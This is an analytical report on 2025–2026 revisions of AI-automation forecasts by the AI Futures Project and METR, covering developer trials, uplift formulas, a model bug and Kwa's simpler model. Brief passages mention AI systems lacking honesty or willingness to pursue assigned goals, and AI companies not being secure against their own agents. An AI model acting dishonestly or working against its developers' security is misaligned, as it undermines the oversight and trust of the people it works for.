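| April 2025 | 2031 | 2028 | Lifland: the April model's results, plus a margin for its flaws |
| July 2025 | 2033 | no entry | "corrections to our timelines model and downlift" |
| August 2025 | no entry | end of 2029 | a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 2030 | Lifland: early results from the new model. Kokotajlo: progress slower than in the scenario |
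| January 2026 | January 2035 | December 2030 | Lifland: adjustments to the new model's output |

"Downlift" is the opposite of uplift, and METR published its trial in July, so Lifland almost certainly meant that trial. His entry is the clearest case in this group of a forecaster citing a field trial as a reason for a later date. But he gave two reasons for the two-year move and did not say how much each contributed. The corrections could account for most of it, since his May changes alone had moved the model's medians by 15 to 18 months. He also seems to have written the entry from memory. Unlike the November entry, it cites no statement from the time, and he wrote in the same history that he had forgotten some or all of his reasons for two of his 2024 moves.

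The cause of Kokotajlo's August change is less clear. Between April and August he pushed his median back by 18 months, counting a bare "2028" as the middle of that year, as the project does. The trial fell in that interval, and he had said that it lengthened his timelines. But when he announced the new figure, he linked it to a talk the day before with Greenblatt, whose views he said he broadly shared, and did not mention the trial. The trial probably contributed to the change, but how much is unclear, perhaps even to Kokotajlo.

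Both forecasters' 2025 revisions were small compared with their earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020, and Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

### The December 2025 model

The model the AI Futures Project published at the end of December still relies on METR's trend but measures progress in effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency, so a company can raise it by buying chips or finding better methods.

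The calculation estimates how much effective compute has gone with each past doubling of the time horizon, then extrapolates to find how much is needed to reach the horizon an Automated Coder requires. Lifland's version set that horizon at about 125 years of human work, up from ten in April, even though the Automated Coder is a weaker milestone than the Superhuman Coder. Kokotajlo set his lower because he thought so long a horizon was far more than automation needs. The model has no separate allowances for large codebases or vague instructions, so the required horizon has to cover every difference between METR's tasks and a company's real work.

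A second curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can automate at each level of effective compute. It reaches 100% at the Automated Coder, and the forecasters' estimate of today's coding uplift sets its lower part. The model uses that share to compute how much coding labour the company has. More labour speeds up experiments, but less than proportionally, because experiments also need computing power. Faster experiments raise software efficiency, subject to the diminishing returns described above, and higher software efficiency raises effective compute.

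After coding, the model covers research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It predicts when AI will match the best human researcher and how quickly progress will accelerate from there.

Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, sooner than the model seemed to allow. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, so his timelines lengthened. He then added a year for caution, which moved his median for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030.

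### Where the five-year delay came from

The project broke down the delay in its Superhuman Coder forecast, using Lifland's median value for every parameter. With those values, the April time-horizon calculation gave January 2027 if successive doublings got easier, and the December model gave December 2031.

| Change | Approximate delay | What the project revised |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter estimates | 1 year | Mostly the growth of time horizons. About 0.6 years came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the April medians implied |
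| Speed-up of research before full automation | 2 years | Diminishing returns, and smaller gains from AI systems short of a Superhuman Coder |
| Compute and labour | 1 year | Slower projected growth in the leading company's chips and staff |
| Experiment compute | 1 year | Computing power for experiments now limits software progress, where April's model counted only labour |

A fair comparison puts the delay at five years at most. If every doubling is equally hard, the April calculation gives September 2028, and the delay is three and a quarter years. Lifland's preferred calculation, built on RE-Bench, already had a median of December 2028 in April. His May corrections moved it to March 2030, less than two years before the new model's date.

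The project attributed two years to a weaker speed-up of research but did not break them down by cause. Diminishing returns must account for a good part of them, since the May correction alone changed the forecast by 13 months. A programming error accounts for some of the rest.

The error was in how the April model filled in AI's help to research between the present and the Superhuman Coder. With a multiplier of 1.1 today and 8.5 at the end, Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to interpolate the part above 1, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway there, the multiplier should have been

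1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

AI 2027's December correction estimates that the bug shifted the model's median by about nine months. The AI Futures Project added that the bug explains only half of the difference in the intermediate values between the old and new models. The other half came from choosing a method that was too optimistic.

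The bug also made the forecast nearly insensitive to present-day evidence. The table repeats both calculations with smaller starting values.

| Speed-up of research today | Halfway value as intended | Halfway value as coded |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| 1.02 | 1.39 | 2.94 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.92 |

If Lifland had decided in July that AI gave researchers no help at all, the faulty code would still have modeled research as running almost three times as fast halfway to the Superhuman Coder. METR's result does not translate directly into this input, because the trial measured programming time on open-source projects, while the input describes the pace of algorithmic progress at AI companies. But even if a forecaster had accepted the trial completely and lowered the input to match, the forecast date would barely have changed.

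The breakdown supports the project's statement that changes to the model mattered more than new evidence. Only the 0.6 years from slow growth in 80% horizons is explicitly a response to new data, specifically benchmark scores. Lifland noted that this adjustment left out contrary evidence, since Claude Opus 4.5 had done well on the 50% horizon. The slower growth in chips and staff could also reflect new information, though this isn't stated in the breakdown. The remaining three years come from structural changes to the model that the project could in principle have made in April.

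### What newspapers made of it

Several newspapers covered the new dates in the following weeks, and some of their comparisons with the earlier dates exaggerated the change. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied in January with a list of errors in the coverage.

When Kokotajlo began writing the scenario, 2027 was his median, but by publication it was only roughly the most likely single year. Lifland told AXRP that moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror wrongly implied that the group had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.

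Some papers also compared that most likely year with the new model's median. The two can be far apart within a single forecast, because these forecasts have a long tail of late dates. For example, after Lifland's May corrections, the time-horizon calculation had a most likely year of 2027 and a median of February 2029. Reporters also mistook the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, when the site showed results for Lifland's more cautious parameters by default. The project has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default.

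Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

### How far the trial reached into the new model

The trial could have affected the December model through the model's estimate of current coding uplift. In a later online discussion, project members gave a median estimate of 1.8 for AI companies, meaning that AI is as useful as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. They assume that speed rises only with the square root of the number of engineers, so 1.8 corresponds to the existing engineers working about 1.34 times as fast, which is the figure comparable to METR's 0.84.

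The project evidently did not take its value from the trial. A higher value is defensible, since AI had improved between the spring and the end of 2025 and staff at AI companies do different work from the maintainers of old open-source projects. But the model could not have used 0.84, the slowdown that METR measured, in any case. It adds AI's labour to people's labour on each task and assumes that the company divides the work in the best possible way, so AI can never leave the company with less coding labour than its people would supply alone.

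An uplift of 1.34 is modest compared with the scenario's 1.5-fold speed-up of software progress by early 2026, especially since research as a whole speeds up by less than coding does. The December post's footnote on the trial gives no sign that the trial encouraged the lower number. In that footnote, the project cited METR's finding about self-reports alongside an Anthropic survey in which staff claimed productivity gains of over 100%, and concluded only that the true effect was unclear but probably above zero. Later in the post, Kokotajlo was less wary of self-reports. One of his reasons for thinking that automation could come soon was that people at Anthropic and OpenAI reported that work was starting to speed up.

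The trial seems to have mattered in July and to have had little influence by December. It helped move Lifland's personal median to 2033 while he was using his judgement to adjust a model he knew was flawed. In November he changed his median to 2035 based on the new model's early results. The later date may still partly reflect the trial through the forecasters' general caution, but the breakdown of the five years does not include it.

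The other field evidence had even less visible effect. The reasons Lifland and Kokotajlo gave in December for their final dates included neither the Remote Labor Index, then two months old, nor the flat employment figures. That is understandable for the Automated Coder, since neither measures programming at an AI company. The omission is odder for TED-AI, defined in the model as an AI able to automate 95% of American remote jobs after three months' preparation by a large technology company. The Index samples remote work, and its top score in October was 2.5%. A forecaster might reasonably reply that the best agents were improving quickly, or that three months of preparation would make a large difference, but neither man made either argument in the post.

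Kokotajlo said that a reliable trend in coding uplift would have changed his mind. He thought uplift was a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons, and wished there had been a high-quality study of it every six months over the past few years. With that evidence, he would at least have refit the model's parameters and perhaps rebuilt the model around uplift. METR's trial provided only one data point. The AI Futures Project went ahead with an uplift formula in August 2026, still without the series of studies he wanted.

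## The AI Futures Project in 2026: earlier dates and a model anchored on coding speed

The AI Futures Project published later dates in December 2025, but on 2 April 2026 it moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The late 2029 and early 2032 medians were already a few months earlier than the 2030 and mid-2032 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had given in December. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. In August the project began to forecast mainly from coding uplift, which METR's trials measure, and in November it shortened its timelines again.

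### The reasons given in April

The project's first four reasons all concern METR's time horizons. The project had switched to METR's enlarged task suite, on which horizons had grown faster, and had added results for Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

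A simplified calculation shows roughly how much each change moved Kokotajlo's date. If the best model had an 80% horizon of one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching a three-year horizon takes about 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Reaching a one-year horizon takes about 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new pace. The faster trend therefore brings the date forward by about 19 months, and the lower requirement by about 6 more. Both effects would be smaller in the full model, where later doublings come more quickly.

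There is less evidence for the lower requirement than for the faster trend. METR's measurements show how fast horizons grow, but not how long a horizon a company needs before it can do without programmers. Kokotajlo said he lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 was impressive. That model completed only 10 of the 240 projects on the Remote Labor Index to a standard a client would accept, which would be evidence for a higher requirement if the Index were a fair sample of a programmer's work. Kokotajlo could reply that most of its projects are not software, but that would not justify moving his TED-AI date by a similar amount.

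Lifland did not adopt Kokotajlo's view of the required horizon. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, he described that view as being that an Automated Coder only has to handle tasks long enough for AI to start improving faster than its tasks get longer, and said he did not fully understand the argument. He guessed that their largest difference outside the model's parameters was "vibes". When they extrapolated the progress of coding agents, Kokotajlo felt that it led to automation in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland felt that it would take longer.

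The project also cited developments outside METR's data. Claude Code had reached more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue in early February, nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing about tenfold a year. Kokotajlo had said in December that fourfold growth during 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, so he was applying a test he had set in advance, although only a few weeks of 2026 had passed when Claude Code reached $2.5 billion.

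Another reason was that some respected researchers at AI companies still expected automated AI research sooner than the project did. Kokotajlo and his co-authors argued that if nobody at the companies thought coding could be automated by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some people there do think so must be slight evidence for it. The argument is sound, but the project already knew in December that these researchers held this view, so their repeating it three months later adds little evidence.

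The AI Futures Project cited no field trials among its reasons for the April change. In February, METR had published a follow-up trial that measured a speedup for both groups of developers but warned that the data were unreliable. The results would have supported the direction of the change, since they were better than the slowdown of early 2025, but the project did not mention them. It did raise its estimate of current coding uplift, explaining in a footnote that time had passed. In the online discussion afterward, a reader concluded that the dates were fairly sensitive to how impressive new models seemed and only slightly sensitive to opinions inside the companies. A member of the project replied that this was basically correct.

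### Replacing the time horizon

By August the project was dissatisfied with its own method, because nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and forecasters disagreed about how much easier each doubling becomes. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two "anchors", coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue, as other ways to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires.

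Each forecaster weighted the three anchors, and coding uplift received the most weight. The uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is easier to estimate than the corresponding time horizon or revenue, and its growth should stay closer to a steady exponential. The main advantage of time horizons is that METR can measure them. That advantage was shrinking by November, when METR staff Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

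There was no comparable series of measurements for coding uplift. The regular trials Kokotajlo had wished for in December still did not exist, so the project relied on surveys and its own judgement.

### The three-parameter formula

The project's simple uplift formula gives results similar to the full model's. If AI's contribution is the part of uplift above 1, the formula is:

months to Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U* − 1) ÷ (U − 1)]

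Here U is coding uplift today, U* is the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives, and D is the number of months U − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's medians are U = 2, U* = 20 and D = 5, which give a wait of about 21 months.

The table holds D and U* at Kokotajlo's values and changes only the uplift in August 2026.

| Uplift entered for August 2026 | Origin of the value | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
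|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labour | 4.8 | 24 | August 2028 |
| 1.2 | METR, developers returning from the first trial | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | METR, newly recruited developers | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 0.84 | METR, early 2025 | none | none | no solution |

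Because the formula depends on the logarithm of AI's contribution, even large disagreements about today's uplift change the forecast date only modestly. Halving the contribution adds one doubling, or five months. Entering 0.04 instead of Kokotajlo's 1, a 25-fold reduction, delays the Automated Coder by less than two years.

The model still gives no date for an uplift of 1 or less. Evidence of a small speedup can therefore push the date back, but evidence of a slowdown cannot be converted into one.

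METR's values describe the tools of late 2025, so entering them for August 2026 is a stress test, not a rival forecast. It is fairer to project them forward first. If the returning developers had an uplift of 1.2 in about November 2025 and the excess above 1 doubled every five months, their uplift would have reached 1.7 by August 2026. That is the same as Greenblatt's estimate and not far below Kokotajlo's, and the Automated Coder would then arrive in August 2028. The newly recruited developers' uplift of 1.04 would have grown only to 1.14, which would move the arrival to July 2029. These figures do not confirm the forecast, because the calculation borrows the project's growth rate. But someone who accepts that rate can also accept METR's follow-up trial and still expect coding to be automated before 2030.

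### From METR's 1.04 to a working value of 2

Kokotajlo described 1.04 as "something like a lower bound" for current uplift, because METR thought its results were too low and the tools had improved since the trial ended.

The figure is a weaker lower bound than it appears. The confidence interval for the new recruits extends below 1, so the measured uplift could be higher than the true one by chance alone. The figure also comes from open-source developers, whereas the formula needs the uplift of engineers at AI companies. Those engineers' uplift is probably higher because they have better models and more practice with them, but the trial provides little evidence of how much higher.

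Kokotajlo based the other end of the range on an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of uplift had a geometric mean of 4. A few very high answers raise a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. Greenblatt, whose private estimate was 1.7, thought uplift was much lower than the survey result. Kokotajlo settled on 2.

He gave more weight to the growth in the survey answers than to their level. In September 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Anthropic's new model, the median answer from staff had been 1.25. Seven months later, with Claude Mythos Preview, the average was 4. AI's reported contribution, the amount above 1, had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months.

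Mythos Preview scored unusually high for its date on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The project therefore worked out when a model of that strength would have appeared on Anthropic's long-run trend. Using that date lengthened the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, thought growth was slower.

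The two surveys are not strictly comparable. The September figure is a median from staff chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and the April figure is a geometric mean. Selecting heavy users probably raised the September figure and so understated the growth, while the change from a median to a geometric mean may have overstated it.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged that staff probably overestimate their own speed, but argued that this doesn't change the growth rate unless the overestimate has also been growing. Whether this is right depends on the kind of error. If staff always report twice AI's true contribution, the true values are 0.125 and 1.5, which is still a twelvefold rise. But staff could instead misjudge their total speed by a fixed factor, as METR's first participants did. Those developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25, which matches the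 September answer at Anthropic. Their measured uplift was 0.84. Dividing both Anthropic figures by the same factor of about 1.5 gives 0.84 and 2.7. The later figure still comfortably supports Kokotajlo's 2, but the earlier one is below 1, so no doubling time can be calculated.

A separate survey points to slower growth. In May 2026 METR (2026) reported that participants estimated a median 3x change in their speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4x to 2x change in the value of their work. Asked about value with the same wording for three dates, they gave 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The excess over 1x rises from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, a doubling time of about seven months, and from 1 to 1.5 in the second, a doubling time of about 20 months. Kokotajlo's formula gives January 2029 with a doubling time of seven months instead of five, and late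 2033 with 20 months.

METR expected gains in speed to overstate gains in value, because people using AI can finish tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do. The respondents were also recalling 2025 and guessing about 2027, and METR saw tentative reasons to distrust the size of their answers. Even so, the survey suggests that the growth rate deserves more doubt than today's uplift. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to seven delays the forecast date by eight months, which is a longer delay than halving AI's present contribution causes.

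### Working faster and working alone

A reader of the August post objected to the whole approach because coding uplift describes programmers who use AI, while the Automated Coder is defined by what AI can do without programmers. The reader pointed out that however much AI multiplies a person's work, the result is still zero if there are no people.

If AI does 95% of a programmer's work instantly and cannot do the rest, the programmer finishes in a twentieth of the time. Under the formula, that uplift of 20 counts as the arrival of an Automated Coder. But a company that dismissed its programmers would have nobody to do the remaining 5%, and if that part included deciding whether the software works, the company could not ship anything.

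The full model deals with this by assumption. Its curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate levels off above 100%, so it must eventually cross 100%, which is when the Automated Coder arrives. The project considered a curve that levels off at exactly 100% but rejected it as unrealistic, because people would then always do some important coding tasks better than AI. Many people would agree that AI will eventually do all coding, but the assumption does little to establish how long the last few per cent will take, which is much of what sceptics dispute.

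Brendan Halstead, one of the August authors, saw a related risk. He thought that AI's lack of honesty or of willingness to pursue the goals it is given, rather than a lack of technical skill, might come to hold back automation. If so, uplift could grow steadily and then slow as it approached the threshold. Past growth should already partly reflect these problems, but Halstead was unsure that honesty and willingness would improve as fast as technical skill. He lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

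### Three anchors that agree

The revenue anchor converts ECI scores into the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead expected this tenfold yearly growth to slow soon and used median growth estimates of five- to sevenfold a year. They then guessed how much annual revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

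The forecasts anchored on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this striking and took it as a reason for somewhat more confidence, since he had guessed the parameters without working out the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose all the parameters, knowing roughly when they expected automation, and all three anchors feed the same model of effective compute. The project conceded that its forecasters might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple formula's results before setting his uplift values.

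Revenue also has weaknesses as a sign of capability. On the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader argued that competition between several equally good companies could hold revenue down however capable their systems became. Another thought that much of 2026's revenue came from pilot projects and from computing deals financed by suppliers, and could keep rising without better AI. Both may be right, so it is hard to tell whether relying on revenue makes the forecast date too early or too late.

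Revenue is also the only anchor that measures anything outside software development. The model doesn't use the Remote Labor Index or any labour statistic to set its parameters. By mid-2026 the best score on the Index had risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, so including it might well have shortened the forecasts.

The omission matters more for TED-AI than for the Automated Coder, because the Remote Labor Index contains little programming. After the April update, a reader asked whether the forecast meant a 50% chance that by July 2029 AI would match expert mechanical engineers at designing machines with hundreds of parts. Design work of this kind is common in the Index but rare in METR's tasks. The project forecasts TED-AI by extending its model of AI research rather than by measuring progress in such work, so an improvement or a stall on the Index would not change the date unless a forecaster adjusted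 it by hand.

The August update also corrected an error that had made dates too early. The code had matched METR's recent horizons with the effective compute that people would have produced without AI. It then ran the forecast with AI's help included, so each further doubling of the horizon seemed to need less effective compute than it did. The correction and the new anchors together left the dates slightly earlier than in April.

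Kokotajlo adopted the model's date for the Automated Coder almost unchanged. Lifland again set his date later than the model's, for the same reasons as in December but by a smaller margin. He noted that a similar margin had worked well for him in April 2025, when the model's date for the Superhuman Coder was December 2028 and his was 2030.

### Grading the scenario

The project also checked its dates by comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

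To turn a pace into a date, the project stretched the time between the scenario's publication in April 2025 and its Automated Coder at the start of 2027. At a pace of 75% the calculation is

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75 = 2027.6

or mid-2027. A pace of 60% gives early 2028, and 90% gives March 2027. Kokotajlo treated the result as a fourth forecast and moved his median for the Automated Coder one month earlier to account for it.

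The measures behind the average varied widely. In the February grading, coding and research uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while the leading companies' revenue was 80%. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which the scenario had predicted more accurately, raised the average. With the 17% alone as the pace, the same calculation would put the Automated Coder in 2035.

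The project explained the low figure by saying that, since publishing the scenario, it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, when the scenario begins. It said events really were behind schedule in this respect, but added that a "pace" is an awkward measure when the starting point has moved. The lower estimate is consistent with METR's first trial, which covered the same months and found no speedup among open-source developers, but the project did not say whether the trial had prompted the change.

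Some of the scenario's other predictions also failed, though its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", matched events well. The section on mid-2026 had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving them priority for computing power, which the AI Futures Project thought had probably not happened. The project also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure against their own AI agents, although the scenario had predicted that they would be. The scenario's largest error concerned how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

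### The November revision

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At this milestone, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his own median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

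They named METR's report on Anthropic as the most important reason. From METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration, mostly due to AI, they calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The figure was so surprising because, under Kwa's rule of thumb and with computing power held fixed, a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress requires a coding uplift of about 7. Kokotajlo's August formula gave an uplift of about 2.5 for November, which would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. The true coding uplift could be lower than 7 if AI is also helping researchers with work other than coding.

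However, METR's range for the acceleration was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. At the bottom of the range, with 80% of the increase due to AI, AI alone would have produced a speed-up of about 1.24 times. This is close to what the August formula gave, so a forecaster who believed the low estimate would have had no reason to change the dates.

Lifland and colleagues calculated the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

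| Method | What it extends | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent progress, continuing at a constant rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Speedups reported by staff, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each further point on AI research | July or December 2027 |
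| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulated runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

Of these, labour uplift was the closest to the project's preferred method in August, and it gave the latest date. Lifland and colleagues thought that an exponential trend might be too cautious, but that the self-reports behind it might be too optimistic.

The filtered model's date, three months after the post, needs the most caution. Filtering keeps the few simulated runs in which AI's contribution had already grown unusually fast, and these runs tend to reach later milestones quickly too. It also treats 1.7 as a known value. A forecaster who still gave the August model some credence would combine its low estimate with METR's uncertain one and get a value in between. The dates became later when the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. The group tried to find out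 why the August model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

METR's report has changed both the date of the forecast and the kind of evidence behind it. In August the AI Futures Project preferred an estimate of how fast engineers work. The November estimate starts from how quickly Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones put it, and then attributes part of the improvement to AI. The estimate therefore rests partly on benchmarks, even though METR's staff gathered the evidence inside a company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

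Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but too large. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complained that forecasters were making changes they should have made months before. In an earlier post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), he pointed out that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. The project's August update came before that documentation, so his complaint applies to the weeks between the documentation and METR's report, not to the August forecast.

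Naam's objection that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply is also relevant to a forecast that starts from test scores. But his figures come from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not published equally detailed data, while METR's come from Anthropic. Neither set of figures can rule out the possibility that AI is speeding up research much more at one company than at the others.

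## METR: reconciling a slowdown with a rising trend

The AI Futures Project took both its time-horizon data and its warning about programmers' reports of their own speed from METR. In mid-2025, METR's two main results seemed to contradict each other. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the software tasks that take people an hour. In METR's developer trial, many tasks took about an hour and most developers used that model or its predecessor, yet the developers were slower with AI than without it.

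In August 2025, a month after publishing the trial, METR offered a partial explanation. METR measures time horizons on tasks that a program can score. A program can check whether code works, but it can't easily check whether a project's maintainers would accept it. For METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), researchers had an AI agent attempt tasks from the trial, then scored both whether its code worked and whether maintainers would accept it.

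### Code that worked but could not be merged

METR chose 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR used only tasks for which the original author had written tests, and started with the shortest tasks. The agent, which ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not see those tests.

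On average, 38% (±19 points) of the agent's attempts passed every test. METR then took one random attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged whether a maintainer could merge it into the project without substantial further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was fit to merge.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
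| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor-quality code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Every attempt had at least three of these problems. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji. Its version worked as well as the maintainer's, but it was longer, duplicated an existing helper function in the project, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR thought a person would need 15 minutes to make it acceptable.

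The finding that none of the agent's work was fit to merge is imprecise because it rests on only 15 attempts. If 18% of the agent's work were fit to merge, METR would still have had about a one in twenty chance of finding none. METR's staff judged the work, not the projects' maintainers. Both projects have unusually strict standards, and better tools or instructions might have improved the basic agent METR used.

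The unfinished work does not fully explain the slowdown either. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring one of the agent's attempts up to standard, compared with 78 minutes to do the task by hand. By those figures, starting from the agent's draft would save almost half the time. But tasks in the trial took 19% longer with AI, so a 78-minute task would take 93 minutes. Developers would have had to spend about 50 of those minutes writing prompts, waiting, reading the output and abandoning failed attempts. METR's estimate leaves out most of that time, because its reviewers could compare the agent's work with a finished solution.

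### What METR changed

METR kept its time-horizon trend and took the test results as support for it, since passing 38% of tasks that average 1.3 hours is close to passing half of the tasks that take an hour. But it changed how it interpreted a horizon. It now thought that automatic scoring probably overstated how useful AI was in practice, and that this contributed to the gap between the trend and the trial.

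METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described the trial as "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in a specific relevant setting" and said that AI might recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend.

The two statements are compatible if the gap between working code and mergeable code stays constant. Suppose the tasks AI can finish to a maintainer's standard are always a tenth as long as its measured horizon. The trend then rises just as fast, and every forecast moves later by 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). That is 23 months at the long-run doubling time of 207 days, or 14 months at the 131 days METR estimated in January 2026. Lifland had made a larger allowance of the same kind in April 2025, requiring a horizon 20 times longer than he thought representative tasks would need.

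If the gap is widening, however, the trend itself is too steep. METR saw the agent make partial progress on tests and documentation, and suggested that these skills could be lagging behind but improving at a similar pace. It had tested only one model, so it could not measure the pace. One reason to expect the gap to widen, according to METR, is that AI companies increasingly train models with automatic rewards, which are hard to design for qualities such as good documentation. AI judges might provide those rewards, but the Center for AI Safety later found that its automated judge greatly overrated the newest models' freelance work.

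### Kwa's simpler timelines model

In February 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa published a timelines model that does not use time horizons. He thought they were too poorly defined to support a forecast and that even rough estimates of uplift would do better. METR (2026) described the model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with eight parameters instead of 33. Kwa built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours, using parameter values he called educated guesses.

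METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets out two equations. One describes how fast software efficiency, S, improves:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so automating half the tasks has the same effect as doubling the staff. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, as in the AI Futures Model.

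The other equation gives the share of tasks automated:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

E is the effective compute, C × S, at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows. The function σ keeps f below 100%, so AI never takes over every task. Kwa chose this to make the forecast conservative. He also left out any acceleration in the growth of time horizons and did not model research taste separately.

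Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. His model calculates uplift as 1 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI can do, which gives an uplift between 1.33 and 2. He also assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, with growth in computing power slowing after 2029. His median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 later in the note. Kwa did not put much weight on the exact date.

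The equations can be rearranged to show what drives the forecast:

uplift − 1 = (C × S ÷ E)^v

The part of uplift above 1 therefore grows by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Six months later, the AI Futures Project assumed that this excess doubles at a steady rate, but only for coding. At Kwa's starting growth rates and a middle value of v, the excess doubles about every nine months, compared with the five months Kokotajlo chose. Kwa's full range for v gives doubling times from 5 to 14 months.

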